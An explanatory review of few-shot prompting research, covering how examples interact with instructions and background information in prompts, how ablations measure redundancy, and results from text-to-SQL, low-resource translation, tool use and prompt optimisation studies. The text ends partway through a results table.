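# Few-shot examples in prompts: what they replace, and how their choice and order affect accuracy

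## What does a few-shot example tell a language model?

Few-shot prompting is a way of setting a task for a language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The user writes a prompt, the text the model responds to, containing a few cases of the task with their answers, followed by a new case for the model to answer. The method drew wide attention when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), could translate, answer questions and do short arithmetic from examples in the prompt, with no further training.

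Besides examples, most prompts describe the task and often supply facts or definitions. Much of this material repeats what the examples already show. Researchers have studied this overlap mostly by breaking prompts into parts and measuring what each part adds.

### The parts of a prompt

A short invented prompt, for sorting a shop's customer messages, has all the usual parts:

```
Put the customer's message into one category: BILLING, FAULT or OTHER.

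A message about paying for a broken product counts as FAULT, not BILLING.

Message: I was charged twice in March.
Category: BILLING

Message: The kettle arrived cracked and I want my money back.
Category: FAULT

Message: The lid broke after a week, and you still took the second payment.
Category:
```

The first line is the instruction, which states the task. The second is background information, a definition that settles an awkward case. Two examples follow, each an input paired with its output. The message about the lid is the query, the new input the model must answer. Each of these separable parts is called a prompt component.

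Examples are also called demonstrations, exemplars or shots. In *The Prompt Report*, a survey of 1,565 papers, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) call the instruction a "directive" and count the output format, the writing style and any role the model should play as other components of a prompt. They advise against calling background information "context", since that word also means everything the model reads.

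The sample prompt deliberately repeats some information. The kettle example applies the definition to a real message, so the definition matters less to a model that picks up the rule from the example. But neither example has the answer OTHER, which appears only in the instruction.

### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a model's adapting to a task from its prompt alone, without any change to its parameters. Fine-tuning, the older method, does change the parameters and typically requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to Brown and colleagues. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has a handful, though GPT-3's few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100, as many as would fit within its limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many-shot prompts have hundreds or even thousands of examples.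 They became practical as that limit rose, to 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025).

Researchers disagree about the word "learning" here. Schulhoff and colleagues call it misleading because the skill may already have been in the training data. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, instead widen the term to cover any use of earlier text that improves later predictions, including following an instruction. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 picked up new tasks from its examples or only recognised tasks from its training. The difference matters in practice, because a good instruction might work as well as examples that only point to a task the model already knows, but examples that teach a new rule need to have correct answers.

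Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, described examples as "task location", meaning that they point the model to a task it has already learned. They tested French-to-English translation on GPT-3 models, scored by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. On the larger model, a prompt with only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, scored 33.3, while ten examples in OpenAI's original style scored 27.9. Adding one example to the bare colon prompt lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story and carried its meaning over into the translation. The test covered one language pair on models that are now long out of date, but it shows that an example can convey unintended information.

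### What one example carries

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, separated four things that an example conveys, all of which the cracked kettle example contains. It shows one of the allowed answers, FAULT. It shows the output format, a single capitalised word after "Category:". It shows the kind of input to expect, short complaints in everyday English. (Rewriting only the input of a still-correct example can lower accuracy, according to *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026).) And it gives some evidence of the rule linking input to output, in this case that a demand for money back over a broken product belongs under FAULT.

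Shuffling the answers among the examples removes only the rule that links inputs to answers. The examples still show the allowed answers, the format and the kind of input, so an example with a wrong answer might still help.

Min and colleagues put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced every correct answer with one drawn at random from the allowed set. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, although the two largest models were tested on only six of the datasets. They used each model with both a direct method, which picks the most likely answer given the input, and a channel method, which picks the answer that makes the input most likely.

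The loss was small. Nearly all of the models dropped by between 0 and 5 points out of 100 when the answers were random, with an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Random answers still beat having no examples at all. Other changes did more damage:

- With sentences from an unrelated news corpus in place of the example inputs, scores fell by a further 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups.
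- With random English words in place of the allowed answers, the direct method lost 5 to 16 points, while the channel method lost 2 at most.
- With the inputs alone, or the answers alone, and so no pairs, the examples were about as good as none, or worse.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned the rule in training, not from the pairs, and that the examples prompted them to use it.

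That conclusion has several limits. When a task allows only two answers, a random answer is right half the time, so random answers withhold the rule without contradicting it. Some of the smaller models, used directly, did hardly better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct examples, so random answers could not lower their accuracy much. The averages also hide some large losses. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news, and lost nearly 10 on a group of classification tasks when every answer in the prompt was wrong. Finally, all of the tasks were established benchmarks, whose rules a model is most likely to know already.

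### What happened with larger models

Reversing the labels in the examples is a sharper test of whether a model follows them than hiding the rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) did this for two-label tasks, so that, for example, every positive review in the prompt was labeled "negative" and vice versa. They still scored the models' answers against the original labels. A model that ignored the examples would keep its score, while one that followed them perfectly would score zero. The small models' scores barely changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned the reversed rule from the prompt and applied it.

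When Wei and colleagues labeled the examples "foo" and "bar", so that the labels' meanings gave no help, accuracy fell a lot for small models but only a little for large ones.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) reconciled this with the earlier result by distinguishing task recognition, in which a model identifies a familiar task and applies what it knows, from task learning, in which it acquires a new link between inputs and answers. They isolated recognition by giving the examples random answers, and learning by using arbitrary symbols as answers and leaving out any description of the task. Across 16 datasets, scores with random answers stayed roughly flat as models grew and as prompts gained examples, while scores with symbols climbed steeply. With 16 examples, two of the largest models did as well with symbols as with the natural labels.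 Min and colleagues had worked mostly with models of 13 billion parameters or fewer and with 16 examples, where the gap between right and random answers is narrowest.

So the 2022 result holds only for some combinations of model size and task, with no clear boundary, and training matters too. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, made models less able to follow flipped answers. With all labels flipped, the plain version of Google's PaLM scored as low as 31% against the original labels, while the tuned version never fell below guessing. Further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability on some datasets, according to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023). Even models that follow a flipped rule may follow it only partly. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships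 but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that preferences from training persisted with as many contrary examples as the prompt could hold.

Newer small models behave in a similar in-between way. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, eight examples on each of eight tasks. Examples with correct labels raised its average accuracy from 69.5% to 79.3%, and examples with flipped labels cut it to 52.8%. On one set of film reviews, flipped labels cut accuracy from 90.4% to 47.4%, which is close to chance, so the model no longer reliably followed the old rule but had not learned the new one.

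Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, found stronger effects with examples that resembled the query. For each query in three sets of political texts, they chose the most similar solved cases as examples and swapped two categories in the labels, such as "assassination" and "terrorism" in reports of violence in Pakistan. They then counted how many of the model's answers in either category moved to the other. For Llama-3.3-70B, given examples but no other guidance on the categories, between 69% and 89% moved, depending on the dataset. Even for Mistral-7B, a smaller model than Krishna Kumar's, 45% to 70% moved. The two studies do not really conflict, because a swap of one pair is easier to pick up than a wholesale reversal, and close neighbours of the query are presumably harder to disregard than random cases.

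However, *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found that shuffling the answers had little effect on two models that take audio as input. Those models used the examples mostly to learn the allowed answers and the format, as in 2022.

When Mishra and colleagues put the original category definitions back into the prompt and kept the examples the same, the share of Llama's answers that changed fell to 9%, 20% and 79% on the three datasets. The examples' influence thus depended on the rest of the prompt. This kind of dependence generally makes it hard to measure what any one component does.

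### How to test whether a component is redundant

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component and measures the effect, usually on accuracy over a fixed set of test queries. A component is redundant if removing it leaves accuracy about the same. This depends on what else the prompt contains, so a component that is redundant in one prompt may matter in another.

Suppose someone tests four versions of the shop's prompt, with the instruction only, examples only, both, or neither. All four list the three allowed answers. The accuracies below are invented.

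| | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 35% | 70% |
| With instruction | 62% | 72% |

The instruction adds 27 points to a prompt without examples but only 2 to a prompt that has them. The examples add 35 points without the instruction and still add 10 with it, so they replace the instruction more fully than it replaces them.

The common practice of deleting one component at a time from the full prompt can mislead here. Deleting only the instruction lowers accuracy by 2 points and deleting only the examples lowers it by 10, which suggests that deleting both would lower it by 12. But deleting both lowers it by 37, because either one can partly make up for the loss of the other.

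One number summarises the overlap: the accuracy with both components, minus the accuracy with each one alone, plus the accuracy with neither. In the invented table this is

72 − 62 − 70 + 35 = −25.

If the two contributions simply added up, the result would be zero. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, averages the same quantity over different sets of other components. It notes that a negative value could mean either that components are redundant or that one suppresses another. A negative value can also occur because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

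An alternative is to average a component's contribution over all the prompts that could include it. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, and *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) applies it to prompts. In the table, the instruction gets (27 + 2) / 2 = 14.5 points and the examples get (35 + 10) / 2 = 22.5, which add up to 37. The average divides the credit fairly, but the relevant figure for deciding whether to delete the instruction from a prompt that already has examples is the 2 points it adds there.

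The number of prompt versions grows quickly as components are added. In *Adaptive Prompting*, Spliethöver, Knebler and colleagues (2025) needed 64 versions to cover five techniques for detecting social bias in text, including definitions and examples. They found that techniques that worked well alone could interfere with each other when combined. A result for one model also may not hold for another. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five components in prompts for AI agents, and the interference between components reversed between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one.

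A clean ablation also changes only one thing. Mishra and colleagues point out that their comparison of a definitions-only prompt with an examples-only prompt removes one component, adds another and rewords the instruction to match, so it cannot isolate the effect of the definitions. Their comparisons that change only the definitions can. On the reports from Pakistan, adding definitions improved Llama-3.3-70B's score by about 11 points when the prompt had no examples, but made no measurable difference when it had them.

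Anyone writing a few-shot prompt therefore needs to know what the examples can replace, which solved cases to include, and how to order them, since reordering the same examples can change the model's answers.

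## Which background information in a prompt can examples replace?

Background information can be almost anything a model might need to look up, such as a definition, a software manual, the layout of a database, or a chapter of a grammar. Solved examples make some of it redundant and leave the rest about as useful as before. The clearest case is text-to-SQL, the task of translating an everyday question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The background information for this task comes in separate pieces, so researchers can remove them one at a time.

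### What a text-to-SQL prompt contains

Suppose the shop keeps its customers and orders in a database. A prompt with one solved example could look like this:

```
create table customers (id int primary key, name text, country text);
create table orders (id int primary key, buyer int, total real,
    foreign key (buyer) references customers(id));

/* Sample values
   customers.country: 'DE', 'FR', 'IE'
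   orders.total: 14.5, 32.0, 80.0 */

Question: Who has placed an order worth more than 50?
select customers.name from orders
    join customers on orders.buyer = customers.id
    where orders.total > 50;

Question: How many orders came from Germany?
```

The two "create table" statements give the table schema, which consists of the table names, the column names and each column's data type. The second statement also has a foreign key, which links the two tables by making each number in the "buyer" column the id of a row in the customers table. The sample values are a few of the entries stored in the tables, called cell values.

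To answer the last question, the model must join the two tables by matching "buyer" to "id" and keep the rows whose country is 'DE'. The solved example already contains that join, so the model could do without the foreign key. But the example doesn't show that the shop stores countries as two-letter codes. Without the sample values, the model might well write 'Germany', and the statement would run without error and return zero.

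*SQLPrompt* (Sun, Arik and colleagues, 2023) describes a database about cars in which two tables have a column called Maker, one numeric and one text. Only the foreign key shows that the numeric column refers to the other table's ID column. Cell values also help a model find the right column. A question about the "amc hornet sportabout (sw)" is hard to answer without knowing which of several columns holds names like that. When Sun and colleagues removed both the keys and the cell values from prompts with no solved examples, the accuracy of one of Google's PaLM models fell from 63.2% to 57.3%.

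### Foreign keys and cell values in 2023

Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023), in *How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL*, measured how each piece of background information affected accuracy as they added solved examples to the prompt. They tested two OpenAI models, Codex (a relative of GPT-3 trained on code) and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, on the development set of Spider, a public benchmark. The set has 1,034 questions about 20 databases. An answer was correct if its SQL statement returned the same result as the reference statement.

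The prompts had 0, 1, 4, 8 or 16 examples, chosen at random from the other questions about the same database. Chang and Fosler-Lussier left out any example whose SQL followed the same template as the correct answer, so that the model could not just copy the template, and they averaged three runs. The table, calculated from their detailed results, shows how many points of accuracy each piece of background added.

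| Examples from the same database | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign keys, Codex | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Foreign keys, ChatGPT | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Cell values, Codex | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Cell values, ChatGPT | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

With sixteen examples in the prompt, foreign keys no longer helped Codex and barely helped ChatGPT, but cell values kept much of their benefit. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for cell values, with the gain falling from 2.0 points to 1.3 for Codex and rising from 1.7 to 1.9 for ChatGPT. The examples helped far more than either kind of information. Sixteen of them raised Codex's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.6% when the prompt otherwise contained only the bare schema.

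These effects are small; a gain of 1.3 points is about 13 of 1,034 questions. Without examples, the gains from cell values were statistically significant for both models, but the gain from foreign keys was significant only for ChatGPT, not for Codex. ChatGPT's gain from cell values dipped to 0.7 points with one example and then recovered, which looks like noise. The table is therefore better evidence for a general contrast between the two kinds of background than for any single entry.

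Another test with Codex used examples about a different database and included that database in the prompt. With the bare schema, sixteen of these examples raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.8 for examples about the same database. Adding foreign keys to a prompt with these examples still raised accuracy by 0.8 points. This is expected because a join between tables of books and publishers doesn't show how a school's tables are related.

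The layout of the cell values also affected accuracy, mainly when the prompt had no examples from the same database. Chang and Fosler-Lussier compared three layouts: SQL commands that insert rows, the first three rows of each table, and three distinct values for each column. Without examples, the column layout beat the insert commands by 3.8 points for Codex and 1.8 for ChatGPT. With four examples from the same database, the gap shrank to 0.3 and 0.2. The reason is unclear. It is probably not just that solved statements show the model how values look inside SQL, because examples from another database show that too, and with those the gap for Codex stayed between 1.4 and 2.2 points.

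### Why joins are easier to pick up than stored values

One of Chang and Fosler-Lussier's sample prompts shows the difference. The database describes a high school and has three tables, for students, friendships and "likes", with four foreign keys between them. One solved example finds the names of the friends of a student called Kyle by joining the friendship table to the student table twice, which writes out two of the four foreign keys in full. The only stored value in the prompt's four examples is the name Kyle.

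A handful of examples can cover most of the joins that a new question needs, because a database has relatively few foreign keys and any statement that combines two tables normally contains at least one. The examples are unlikely to include the particular value the question asks about, because a database can store thousands of values and a typical statement mentions at most two. They may still show the format of a column, as an example with the code 'FR' would for the shop's countries. This could explain why Codex gained somewhat less from cell values with 16 examples than with none.

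A brief search found no repeat of this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still put this material in their prompts. *Skeletons Matter* (2025), for example, lists key constraints and three sample values for each column, even in its standard test set-up. In this literature, "examples" can also mean cell values. The "retrieved examples" in *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) are stored values that match the question.

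The closest recent experiment removed database information but did not vary the solved examples. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that sees business names for the data and learns the real table and column names from a single tool. Without that tool, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to guess the real names. It could often do so when they resembled the business names, solving 76.8% of the tasks, but it solved only 22.2% after the researchers replaced the real names with meaningless codes such as "t_8e107".

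Foreign keys are often easy to guess in the same way. A column called "student_id" in a table of friendships almost certainly refers to the id column of the student table. This may partly explain why including the keys raised accuracy by only a point or two in 2023, even without examples. The result could be different for a database with cryptic column names.

### A grammar book and the sentences inside it

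A grammar book contains both explanations and examples, so it allows a similar test on a very different task. Earlier work had suggested that a model could learn to translate Kalamang, a recently documented language absent from its training data, from one grammar book in its prompt. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book was responsible. They separated the Kalamang sentences and words with English translations, which made up less than a fifth of the text, from the remaining grammatical explanations. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each part alone, the whole book, or no book.

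Translations of 100 test sentences were scored with CHRF++, which measures how many short runs of characters and words a translation shares with the reference, with a maximum score of 100.

| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the book | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

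The book's explanations raised the score for translation into English by 14.8 points when the prompt lacked the translated material, and lowered it by 0.3 when the prompt included it. For translation into Kalamang, they raised the score by 11.6 points without that material and by 3.6 with it. When Aycock and colleagues put the translated sentences in a cleaner format with a word-by-word analysis under each, the score for translation into Kalamang rose to 33.7, and the advantage of the whole book shrank to 0.7. That analysis labels endings by their grammatical function, so the annotated examples still gave the model some of the grammar.

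Even the gain from the explanations alone may have little to do with grammar, because they also contain Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues fitted a line relating each prompt's score to the share of the test sentences' vocabulary that appeared in it. All of the prompts fell within the line's 95% confidence band, and prompt length did not predict the score. A prompt with about five sentences chosen for each word of the text to be translated scored 38.9 into Kalamang, better than the whole book, and was less than a hundredth as long. It did slightly worse than the book into English. The researchers also trained a small translation model on the book's sentences alone, which scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the entire book.

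The result also held for Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini had seen in training. The test set had 1,012 sentences for each language. Adding the explanations to the translated material changed the Nepali scores by half a point or less and lowered the Guarani scores by 3 to 4 points.

The explanations did little better on more grammatical tasks. Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to label the parts of Kalamang words with their meanings and functions, and it got 45.4% right with the translated material, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. Adding a structured summary of the language's general features, such as its word order, to the translated material raised the score to 46.1%. A gain of 0.7 points on a test of 447 words is too small to mean much, but the same summary also gave the best results when the model had to pick which of two versions of a sentence was the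 original.

Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) appear to contradict this in *Back to School*. They tested 16 languages with OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, adding a grammar book to prompts that already had dictionary entries and a few translated sentences. On average, the book lowered the score from 30.3 to 26.7 for translation from English but raised it from 35.7 to 37.5 for translation into English. Most of that gain came from five languages with very little online presence, whose average rose by 4.7 points, compared with 0.5 for the other eleven. The score for Natugu rose from 9.9 to 23.7.

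The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Hus and Anastasopoulos gave the model whole books, including example sentences, so the gain may not have come from the explanations. Without the books, their prompts had only a few translated sentences, so a book would add many new words in a language the model hardly knew. But both studies used models from 2024, and a newer model might benefit more from a written rule.

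### When a manual replaces the examples

Background can also make examples redundant, as several experiments on tool use have found. A tool is a program that a model can call, such as a search engine or an image detector, and its documentation explains what it does and how to call it. In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a version of ChatGPT on three benchmarks with different numbers of examples, with and without documentation. When the model had documentation, it did as well with no examples as it did with 16 on maths problems about tables and with 12 on questions about pairs of images. On school science questions, it did better with no examples than with ten. Without documentation, its accuracy dropped sharply as the number of examples fell.

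The documentation helped less when the model could work out more for itself. With no examples, it raised accuracy on the science questions only from 78.3% to 79.9%, but on the image questions from zero to 63.4%, because those required calls to 20 specialised modules that the model had no other way of knowing about.

Hsieh and colleagues then built a test with 200 commands, copied from Google's cloud-computing service and renamed so that no model could have seen them. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by the overlap between the model's commands and the correct ones. ChatGPT scored 0.13 with nothing in the prompt, 0.19 with its best set of examples, and 0.45 with documentation alone. With both documentation and examples, it scored between 0.42 and 0.44.

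A few examples cannot cover 200 commands and all their options. In one case, the examples showed how to copy files but not how to set the port. The model used "-P", which is correct for a familiar Linux command, instead of "--port", which the documentation lists for this one. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of documentation, since a keyword search picked out relevant pages for each question, but the examples have the same problem here as with the shop's country codes.

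In *Meta-Tool*, Sachin Kumar (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, with documentation only, five examples only, both, and neither. The four benchmarks covered calls to machine-learning libraries (Gorilla), SQL for large company databases (Spider 2.0), web navigation (WebArena) and the command line (InterCode). The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| | Neither | Documentation only | Five examples only | Both |
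|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 0 | 2 | 34 | 38 |
| Spider 2.0 | 4 | 24 | 62 | 64 |
| WebArena | 0 | 26 | 28 | 32 |
| InterCode | 10 | 50 | 44 | 54 |
| Average | 3.5 | 25.5 | 42.0 | 47.0 |

On average, documentation raised accuracy by 22 points without examples and by 5 points with five examples. On Spider 2.0, the gain fell from 20 points to 2. Each benchmark had only 50 tasks, so 2 points is a single task. Documentation also partly replaced examples, which added 38.5 points without documentation and 21.5 with it. On the command-line tasks, examples added just 4 points when the prompt included documentation.

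Later examples generally helped less than earlier ones. With documentation in every prompt, the average rose from 27% with no examples to 35% with one, 41% with two, 43% with three, 46% with four and 47% with five. (The 27% comes from a separate table in the paper and differs slightly from the 25.5% above.) The command-line results stayed between 46% and 54% at every number of examples, while Gorilla rose from 2% to 24% with the first example.

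Gorilla is the only benchmark where neither documentation nor examples replaced the other. Documentation added 2 points without examples and 4 with them. Gorilla's scoring is strict about the form of a call, and all 31 failures with five examples were format errors. Examples show that form directly, and the documentation evidently did not convey it well enough. The documentation did not make up for bad examples either. When Kumar replaced two of the five examples with malformed ones, the Gorilla score fell from 38% to 14%, while the Spider 2.0 score fell only from 64% to 56%.

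### Removing fields from citation prompts

Sometimes part of a prompt is redundant for reasons unrelated to the examples. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, studied prompts that ask why one scientific paper cites another, for instance as background or to use its method. They tested eight open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters with zero, one or three examples, and also with six on the benchmark with six categories. The prompts gave the sentence containing the citation, the abstracts and author lists of the two papers, or both. Scores are macro-F1, which averages over the categories, runs from 0 to 1, and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

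Adding the abstracts and author lists to the sentence rarely helped gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On SciCite, the benchmark with three categories and 1,466 test cases, the score changed by +0.013 with no examples, zero with one, and −0.026 with three, and only the last difference was significant. On the other benchmark, ACL-ARC, scores were about 0.09 to 0.14 lower with the extra fields at every number of examples, but it had only 92 usable test cases and none of those differences was significant.

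Even without examples, the abstracts were of little use when the prompt included the citation sentence, so the three examples did not make them redundant, at least for this model. Testing only the prompt with three examples could not have shown this. An ablation meant to show that examples replace some piece of information therefore also needs to test whether that information helps when there are no examples.

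Examples did not make up for a missing citation sentence. On SciCite, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.426 with the abstracts alone and no examples, and 0.419 with the abstracts and three examples. With the citation sentence alone, it scored 0.736 without examples and 0.758 with three. Examples could hardly replace the sentence, since each query has its own.

On SciCite, Bezerra and Amancio also compared a minimal prompt with one that defined every category. Both prompts included three examples, one for each category. The fuller prompt raised the score from 0.663 to 0.758 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.629 to 0.657 for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. However, each definition came with an illustrative sentence, which may have served as an extra example and contributed to the gain. They did not run the same comparison without the three examples, so we can't tell whether the examples made the definitions less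 useful.

### What the redundant cases have in common

Examples made background information redundant when they already contained the facts that the new query needed. They could cover the joins of a small database and the vocabulary of the Kalamang test sentences, but not most stored values or the options of 200 commands. Redundancy therefore depends on the particular query and set of examples, and an average over a test set can hide the difference between queries that the examples cover and those they don't.

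*A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows that difference within a single prompt. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B write programs to calculate the forces on beams. Their prompt included a complete worked program, short examples of particular functions, a list of reasoning steps to follow and some rules about the code. They removed one component at a time and ran each of three new problems 500 times.

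Two of the problems involved beams that extend past one of their supports, which are closer to the beam types in the examples. Removing the reasoning steps made no difference on these, and the agent still succeeded in 100% and 99.8% of runs. The third problem involved a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end only, which the prompt never showed. Removing the steps there lowered the success rate from 99.6% to 78.4%. Three problems are thin evidence, but this is what we would expect if the need for reasoning steps depends on how well the examples cover the problem.

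Coverage may also explain why definitions seem to lose their value in some studies but not in others. Mishra and colleagues used the solved cases most similar to each query as examples, and found that with these in the prompt, definitions made no measurable difference on the reports from Pakistan. The SciCite prompts had one example per category, chosen without regard to the query. Examples similar to the query are more likely to show how to classify the difficult cases that definitions are meant to resolve. Differences in the models and tasks could also be responsible.

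In the beam study, a complete worked program did not fully replace the rules about the code. The rules listed blocks that every program had to include, and the worked program presumably had them too. But when Liu and colleagues removed the rules and kept the worked program, success fell to 93.6% and 97.0% on the two overhanging beams and to 55.6% on the cantilever, mostly because the model left out essential blocks. A worked program does not show which parts are compulsory and which belong only to that problem.

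## Are instructions still needed once examples are given?

Instructions overlap with examples more than background information does, because instructions and examples both show the model what the task is. Researchers have measured the overlap by deleting instructions, replacing them with wrong ones, and searching for better instructions and better examples separately.

### Deleting parts of a task definition

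Most of the early experiments used Super-NaturalInstructions, which contains more than 1,600 language tasks. Each task has a definition, a short paragraph written for human annotators that describes the input, the action to take and the expected output. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) sorted the sentences of the English definitions into eight types, such as descriptions of the input, lists of the allowed labels and explanations of what each label means. They then deleted some types from every definition, retrained the model on the shortened versions and scored it on 76 tasks it had not trained on.

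Every prompt also had two solved examples, so the results show what a definition adds to examples. The scores are Rouge-L (maximum 100), which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. The model is Google's T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters.

| Definition in the prompt | All tasks | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 53.6 | 70.8 | 41.2 |
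| Without secondary details | 52.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| Without any description of the input | 51.6 | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| Without label information | 43.9 | 55.3 | 35.5 |
| None | 44.3 | 55.6 | 36.0 |

The secondary details made up 44% of the text, and deleting them lowered performance by 1.5 points. The label information made up 20%, but deleting it lowered performance by almost 10 points, as much as deleting the whole definition. This is consistent with the limits of two examples, which demonstrate the kind of input well but can show at most two labels and give little information about the boundaries between labels. Yin and colleagues could not explain why deleting label information also hurt performance on generation tasks, which have no labels.

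The definitions did not need to be well written. A form that listed only the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and labels scored 53.2, almost the same as the complete definition. In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues removed phrases from the definitions, without retraining the model, as long as the score did not fall. T5-XL's definitions shrank to 41% of their length and much of the remaining text was broken English, but the model's score on new questions from the same tasks rose from 50.3 to 53.1.

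So examples made much of the definition redundant, but not all of it, and larger models gained more from the rest. A complete definition added 1.5 points for a model with 400 million parameters, 4.0 for one with 770 million and 9.4 for T5-XL. The smallest model did hardly better than a program that copied the input or guessed a label, so it probably could not use a definition. All three models are tiny by current standards and were specially trained on definitions of this kind.

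### Replacing the definition with a wrong one

Another test is to give the model the definition of a different task. If the examples make the model ignore the definition, a wrong definition should not lower accuracy. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, using the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, which they had trained on the same collection of tasks.

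They concluded that a random definition with two correct examples mostly beats the correct definition with no examples. But in the six categories scored by exact match, the smaller model did better with the random definition and examples in three and worse in three. For questions about whether a text contains the answer, the scores were 53.3 with the random definition and examples and 49.8 with the correct definition alone. For textual entailment, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, they were 28.3 and 40.1, respectively.

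A wrong definition also lowered scores substantially when the examples were present. The 11-billion-parameter model lost between 8 and 25 points in each of those six categories. In the six categories that call for longer answers, it lost less than 2 points in three, but 22 points in a task about finding the overlap between two texts. A model that had abandoned the definition would not have lost 25 points to a wrong one, so the survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) overstates the finding when it describes models as having "abandoned" the definition when examples were available.

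Examples clearly made the exact wording matter less. When Gu and colleagues randomly shuffled the words of each definition, the smaller model's scores in the exact-match categories fell by 5 to 46 points without examples and by 1 to 7 points with them.

The same pattern appeared in FLAN, a much larger model with 137 billion parameters. Its scores varied less from one wording of the instruction to another when the prompt also contained examples. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, made FLAN by instruction tuning on 62 datasets, with about ten differently worded instructions for each. Such training can also make instructions more useful by themselves. FLAN without examples beat GPT-3 with examples on 10 datasets, although the two models differ in more than their training on instructions. Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that ask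 the model to finish a sentence, because the unfinished sentence already makes the task obvious.

### How automatic prompt optimisation works

The people who wrote these definitions did not test them on the model, so a better instruction might have added more. In automatic prompt optimisation, a program proposes many versions of a prompt, runs each on a development set (labelled data kept separate from the test set) and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. It can vary the instruction, the examples or both.

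*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of search. Its main tests used 26 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems including logic puzzles, arithmetic and spotting sarcasm. For each task, the researchers searched on 20% of the questions, usually about 50, and tested on the rest. Every search started from the instruction "Let's think step by step."

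For instructions, they ran four published methods, each of which uses a second, usually stronger, model to write new candidates:

- APE paraphrases the instructions that have scored best so far.
- ProTeGi shows the second model the questions that the first one got wrong, asks for a critique and rewrites the instruction to address it.
- PromptAgent works in a similar way but plans its changes with a tree search.
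- OPRO lists earlier instructions with their scores and asks for a better one.

The search for examples needed no second model. Evaluating an instruction on the development set produces many correct answers from the model, and these answers, with their reasoning, can serve as examples. Random search tried 32 random sets of three examples and kept the set with the highest accuracy. Mutation started from eight random sets, kept the best, and repeatedly swapped one of its examples for another. Every search, whether for instructions or examples, could test 32 prompts on the development set.

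### Instruction search against example search

The table gives average accuracy in percent. The instruction search method is ProTeGi, the best of the four methods overall on Google's PaLM 2. The example search method is mutation, except in the rows for GPT-3.5 and for MMLU (a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects), which use random search.

| Model and tasks | Neither | Instruction search | Example search | Both |
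|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, 26 tasks | 60.3 | 68.1 | 72.9 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, 26 tasks | 63.1 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
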